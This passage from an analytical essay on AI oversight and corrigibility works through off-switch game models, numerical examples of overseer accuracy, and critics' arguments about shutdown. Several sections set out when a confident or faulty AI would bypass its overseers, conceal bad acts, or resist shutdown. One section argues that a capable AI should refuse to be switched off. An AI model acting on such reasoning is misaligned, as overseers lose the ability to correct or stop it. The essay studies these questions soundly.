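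Vickers and colleagues compare a test with giving everyone a biopsy and with giving nobody one. Overseers have a similar option, which is to switch the system off. The table shows the poor overseer's average result per output, counting the benefits of good outputs and the losses from bad ones.

| Loss from a bad output | Let everything through | Let the overseer decide | Switch the system off |
|---|---|---|---|
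| 10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 75 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | −8.06 | 0 |

Letting this overseer judge each output is the best option only if a bad output causes a loss between about 50 and 105. If the loss is larger, it is better to switch the system off. An overseer who stopped 80% of bad outputs, with the same false-alarm rate, would be the best option for losses between about 6 and 470.

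An overseer can also use the right to correct by switching the system off. For this she needs to know roughly how often bad outputs occur and how much harm they do, but she doesn't need to recognise any particular one. If a bad output does 1,000 units of harm, the right is worth about 9 units per output to an overseer who knows both, however badly she judges individual cases. An investigation like METR's at Anthropic might provide some of this knowledge.

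An overseer who wants to keep the system running could become more suspicious instead. With the same skill, she could stop 30% of bad outputs and about 19% of good ones. Her right to correct would then be worth 2.81 per output if a bad output causes a loss of 1,000, but −0.16 if the loss is 10. Gaube and colleagues note that the losses people expect from errors and interventions affect how they interpret warning signs, so an overseer who underestimates the harm will probably let too much through.

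Nobody knows how much harm a superhuman AI's bad outputs would do, but the right to correct can be worth keeping even if great harm is unlikely. Suppose a bad output has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of harm and a 10% chance of doing 1,000. The average harm is 109 units, and the poor overseer's right is worth about +0.06.

The formula also leaves out the work of checking outputs, and a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed them to review 29.6%.

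### Repeated chances

An overseer who misses most bad acts may still catch a system that keeps committing them. If she has a 10% chance of catching each act, independently of the others, her chance of catching at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. One catch may be enough if it leads people to stop or repair the system. If a system would commit 100 bad acts and she blocks only those she catches, 90 get through on average. If her first catch leads to a successful repair, the average falls to about nine.

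Her first alarm would probably be false, though. If 1% of outputs are bad, she stops about 50 good ones for every bad one. Someone with more time would have to investigate her alarms before retraining the system, or they would keep retraining it to fix faults it didn't have.

The 88% also assumes that she has an independent 10% chance of catching each act. She might have a 10% hit rate because she always recognises one kind of bad act in ten and never recognises the other nine. If a system committed 20 acts of the same kind, the chance that she caught any of them would be 10%. Her chances would also be worse if the system learned which acts she noticed and concealed the rest.

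Later chances to correct an AI don't help if its first bad act is irreversible. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines a corrigible AI that accepts reprogramming because it is probably flawed, so that people might get it right after 10,000 tries, though they would have to survive all the earlier ones. Holtman (2019) warns that people might not survive discovering a flaw in an AI's goals, even if the AI would let them fix it. He therefore recommends making the AI's initial goals as safe as possible, as well as making it corrigible.

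### Whether an AI would leave its off switch alone

So far, the system has always stopped when the overseer told it to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an AI would have a reason to let a human stop it. A robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for her. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure what that is.

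In a simple version where the action has only two possible results, the robot has the same three options as in the table. Waiting is better than acting at once if qhL − (1 − q)fB is positive, where q is now the robot's estimate of the probability that the action is bad. A perfectly rational human who knows what she wants would stop every bad action and no good ones. The formula then reduces to qL, which can't be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling its off switch.

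But if the robot is certain the action is good, q is zero and the formula reduces to −fB, so any chance that she will stop it by mistake is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler couldn't understand a problem with its driving.

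In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise nothing happens, so asking is worth 18 on average.

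If Rob is more confident and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5 by asking. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice's answer. If Rob took her yes for a no, or her no for a yes, 2% of the time, asking would be worth only about 39.7, and Rob would do better to book without asking. The less confident Rob would still do better to ask unless it misheard more than about 31% of the answers.

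The result is the same whether Rob mishears Alice or she gives the wrong answer. As an AI becomes more confident about what people want, it therefore has less reason to tolerate their mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that an AI facing a fallible human will preserve its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. The poor record of human oversight would then give a confident, well-intentioned AI a reason to bypass its overseers.

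Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who makes mistakes mostly about unimportant decisions. An AI would have more reason to defer to her than to someone equally likely to get any decision wrong. Overseers of a superhuman AI may not be like her, because a very harmful error can be subtle. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalised the model to any pattern of human mistakes and any AI beliefs, and found that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

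Neth adds that an AI might not value the information it could get by asking. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome, for example, might avoid evidence that could mislead it. Asking can also be a bad choice for an AI that isn't sure it will update its beliefs correctly.

A poor overseer can still be useful to an AI that asks for help at the right moments. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Overman and Bayati tested this in a simulation where the AI's usual route across a grid ran through lava. The overseer didn't know the AI's goal, and when she intervened she picked at random among the moves that avoided immediate danger. The AI still learned to ask when lava was near, and it reached its goal without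 entering any.

The overseer in this test needed only to recognise lava. She also depended on the AI's cooperation, because the game doesn't let her intervene when the AI acts without asking. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that benefits from acting more independently can't make the human worse off. They treat those conditions as requirements for designers to meet, but a superhuman AI wouldn't necessarily satisfy them.

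### When the AI knows more

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following value to both the woman and the AI.

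| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before it runs the code. If she has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or +1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average result is (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = +7/4. The AI now bypasses her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing.

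Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her, as long as they share the same goal. If the AI already uses everything she knows, she can't correct a mistake it has missed. This would apply to a superhuman AI only if it also knew what its overseers want, the one subject on which they might still know more.

Telling the human more doesn't always make the AI defer more. In a variant of the file-deletion game, the AI asks the human less often when she knows the exact version of her operating system than when she knows only its first digit. The average result still improves, from 1 to 4/3, because the human and the AI can coordinate better.

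The AI could always defer without loss if it could tell her everything it had observed. In the first file-deletion game, it would only have to tell her which code it had. She would then agree whenever the code matched her computer, and the average result would rise to +2. A superhuman AI might have to explain far more than its overseers could understand. Garber and colleagues show that a limited ability to communicate can even make an AI defer less.

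These results assume a single decision, a rational human and no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues also warn that the shared payoff may leave out things the human cares about, so an AI that maximises it by avoiding shutdown may still do something she would not want. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes a small set of goals for the AI that guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of their game.

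### When the AI has the wrong goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if programmers make a mistake when they give the AI its goal. In its example, an AI chooses between a safe action, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has made the AI value the −50 outcome as a large gain, in which case it takes the risky action whatever she tells it to do.

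Suppose she always orders the safe action. In 90% of cases the AI works and obeys, which is worth 1. In another 5% the AI is faulty and takes the risky action anyway, but the action happens to be harmless, which is worth 2. In the last 5% she loses 50, which alone lowers the average by 2.5. The average is −1.5, and no other orders would make it positive.

An off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it, because a faulty AI will ignore the order to shut down. But if programmers hard-code the AI to obey that order, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, so the average result is +0.9.

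The overseer only has to notice that the AI disobeyed her, which doesn't require knowing as much as the AI or finding the programming error. If she gave the shutdown order in 10% of the faulty cases, the average would improve from −1.5 to about −1.3, so her right would be worth something but the AI would still do more harm than good. To make the average positive, she would have to give the order in about 63% of the faulty cases. That seems achievable when the AI openly disobeys, but much harder when a faulty AI appears to comply.

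Hard-coding also fails if the AI can avoid the situation in which the off switch works. Programmers could reward the AI for shutting down, but it might then shut down when nothing was wrong. If they instead made it indifferent to being shut down, it might dismantle the switch for even a tiny gain. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that the AI has no incentive to remove. Engineers should be able to check the module thoroughly, and it should work even if they have made serious mistakes elsewhere.

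Garber's and Carey's models have opposite implications because they make different assumptions about the AI's goal. If the AI shares the human's goal, its extra knowledge benefits her, and deferring to her may waste that knowledge. If the AI has the wrong goal, extra knowledge may only make it better at harming her. So the case against deferring to a less informed human depends on the AI having the right goal.

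Letting an AI bypass people may be justified only if we are highly confident in its goals. In the file-deletion game, bypassing the human some of the time raises the average result by 0.75. Suppose bypassing people gains 0.75 if an AI's goals are right and loses 50 if they are wrong. Bypassing them is then worthwhile on average only if the chance of wrong goals is below about 1.5%.

### An AI that warns against its own shutdown

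Some critics of corrigibility argue that a sufficiently capable AI should resist being switched off if it can foresee the consequences better than people can. If shutting it down would cause a disaster that only it foresees, they say, an AI that lets people go ahead is failing them, much as a self-driving car would fail a toddler riding in it if it stopped on a motorway whenever she pressed a button.

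Supporters of corrigibility reply that the AI's forecast may be the fault that people need to correct. A defective AI may sincerely expect its shutdown to cause a disaster. If it is allowed to refuse shutdown whenever it expects a disaster, people cannot stop it in some of the cases where they most need to.

An AI's warning can be evidence that it is faulty. Suppose 5% of AI systems are faulty, and half of those would warn that switching them off would cause a disaster. If shutdown is rarely dangerous, perhaps only 1% of sound systems would give the same warning. An AI that gives the warning then has about a 72% chance of being faulty. But if people depend on these systems so heavily that half of the sound ones would also give it, the chance is 5%.

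The critics' argument is therefore stronger for an AI that runs a country's power grid than for a prototype in a laboratory. But even that AI could warn its operators and still obey. They could then check its forecast, or hand over its work gradually before switching it off. If they ignored a correct forecast, they would suffer the disaster, but if the AI could refuse, they would have no protection against a false one.

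Other critics worry more about the people who would hold the right. Someone with the power to retrain an AI could turn a sound system into a harmful one, by mistake or on purpose. The only harm from intervening that the formula includes is the benefit lost when an overseer stops a good output. For the poor overseer, whose right is worth 0.95 per output, that value would disappear if about one in 50 of her mistaken interventions caused a loss of 1,000.

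Depending on an AI also makes each mistaken shutdown more harmful. Even if a bad output does 1,000 units of harm, the poor overseer's right to correct is worth having only while each mistaken intervention does less than about 20. A country that kept enough engineers able to run its power grid without the AI could limit that harm, even if the engineers got no better at judging the AI's decisions.
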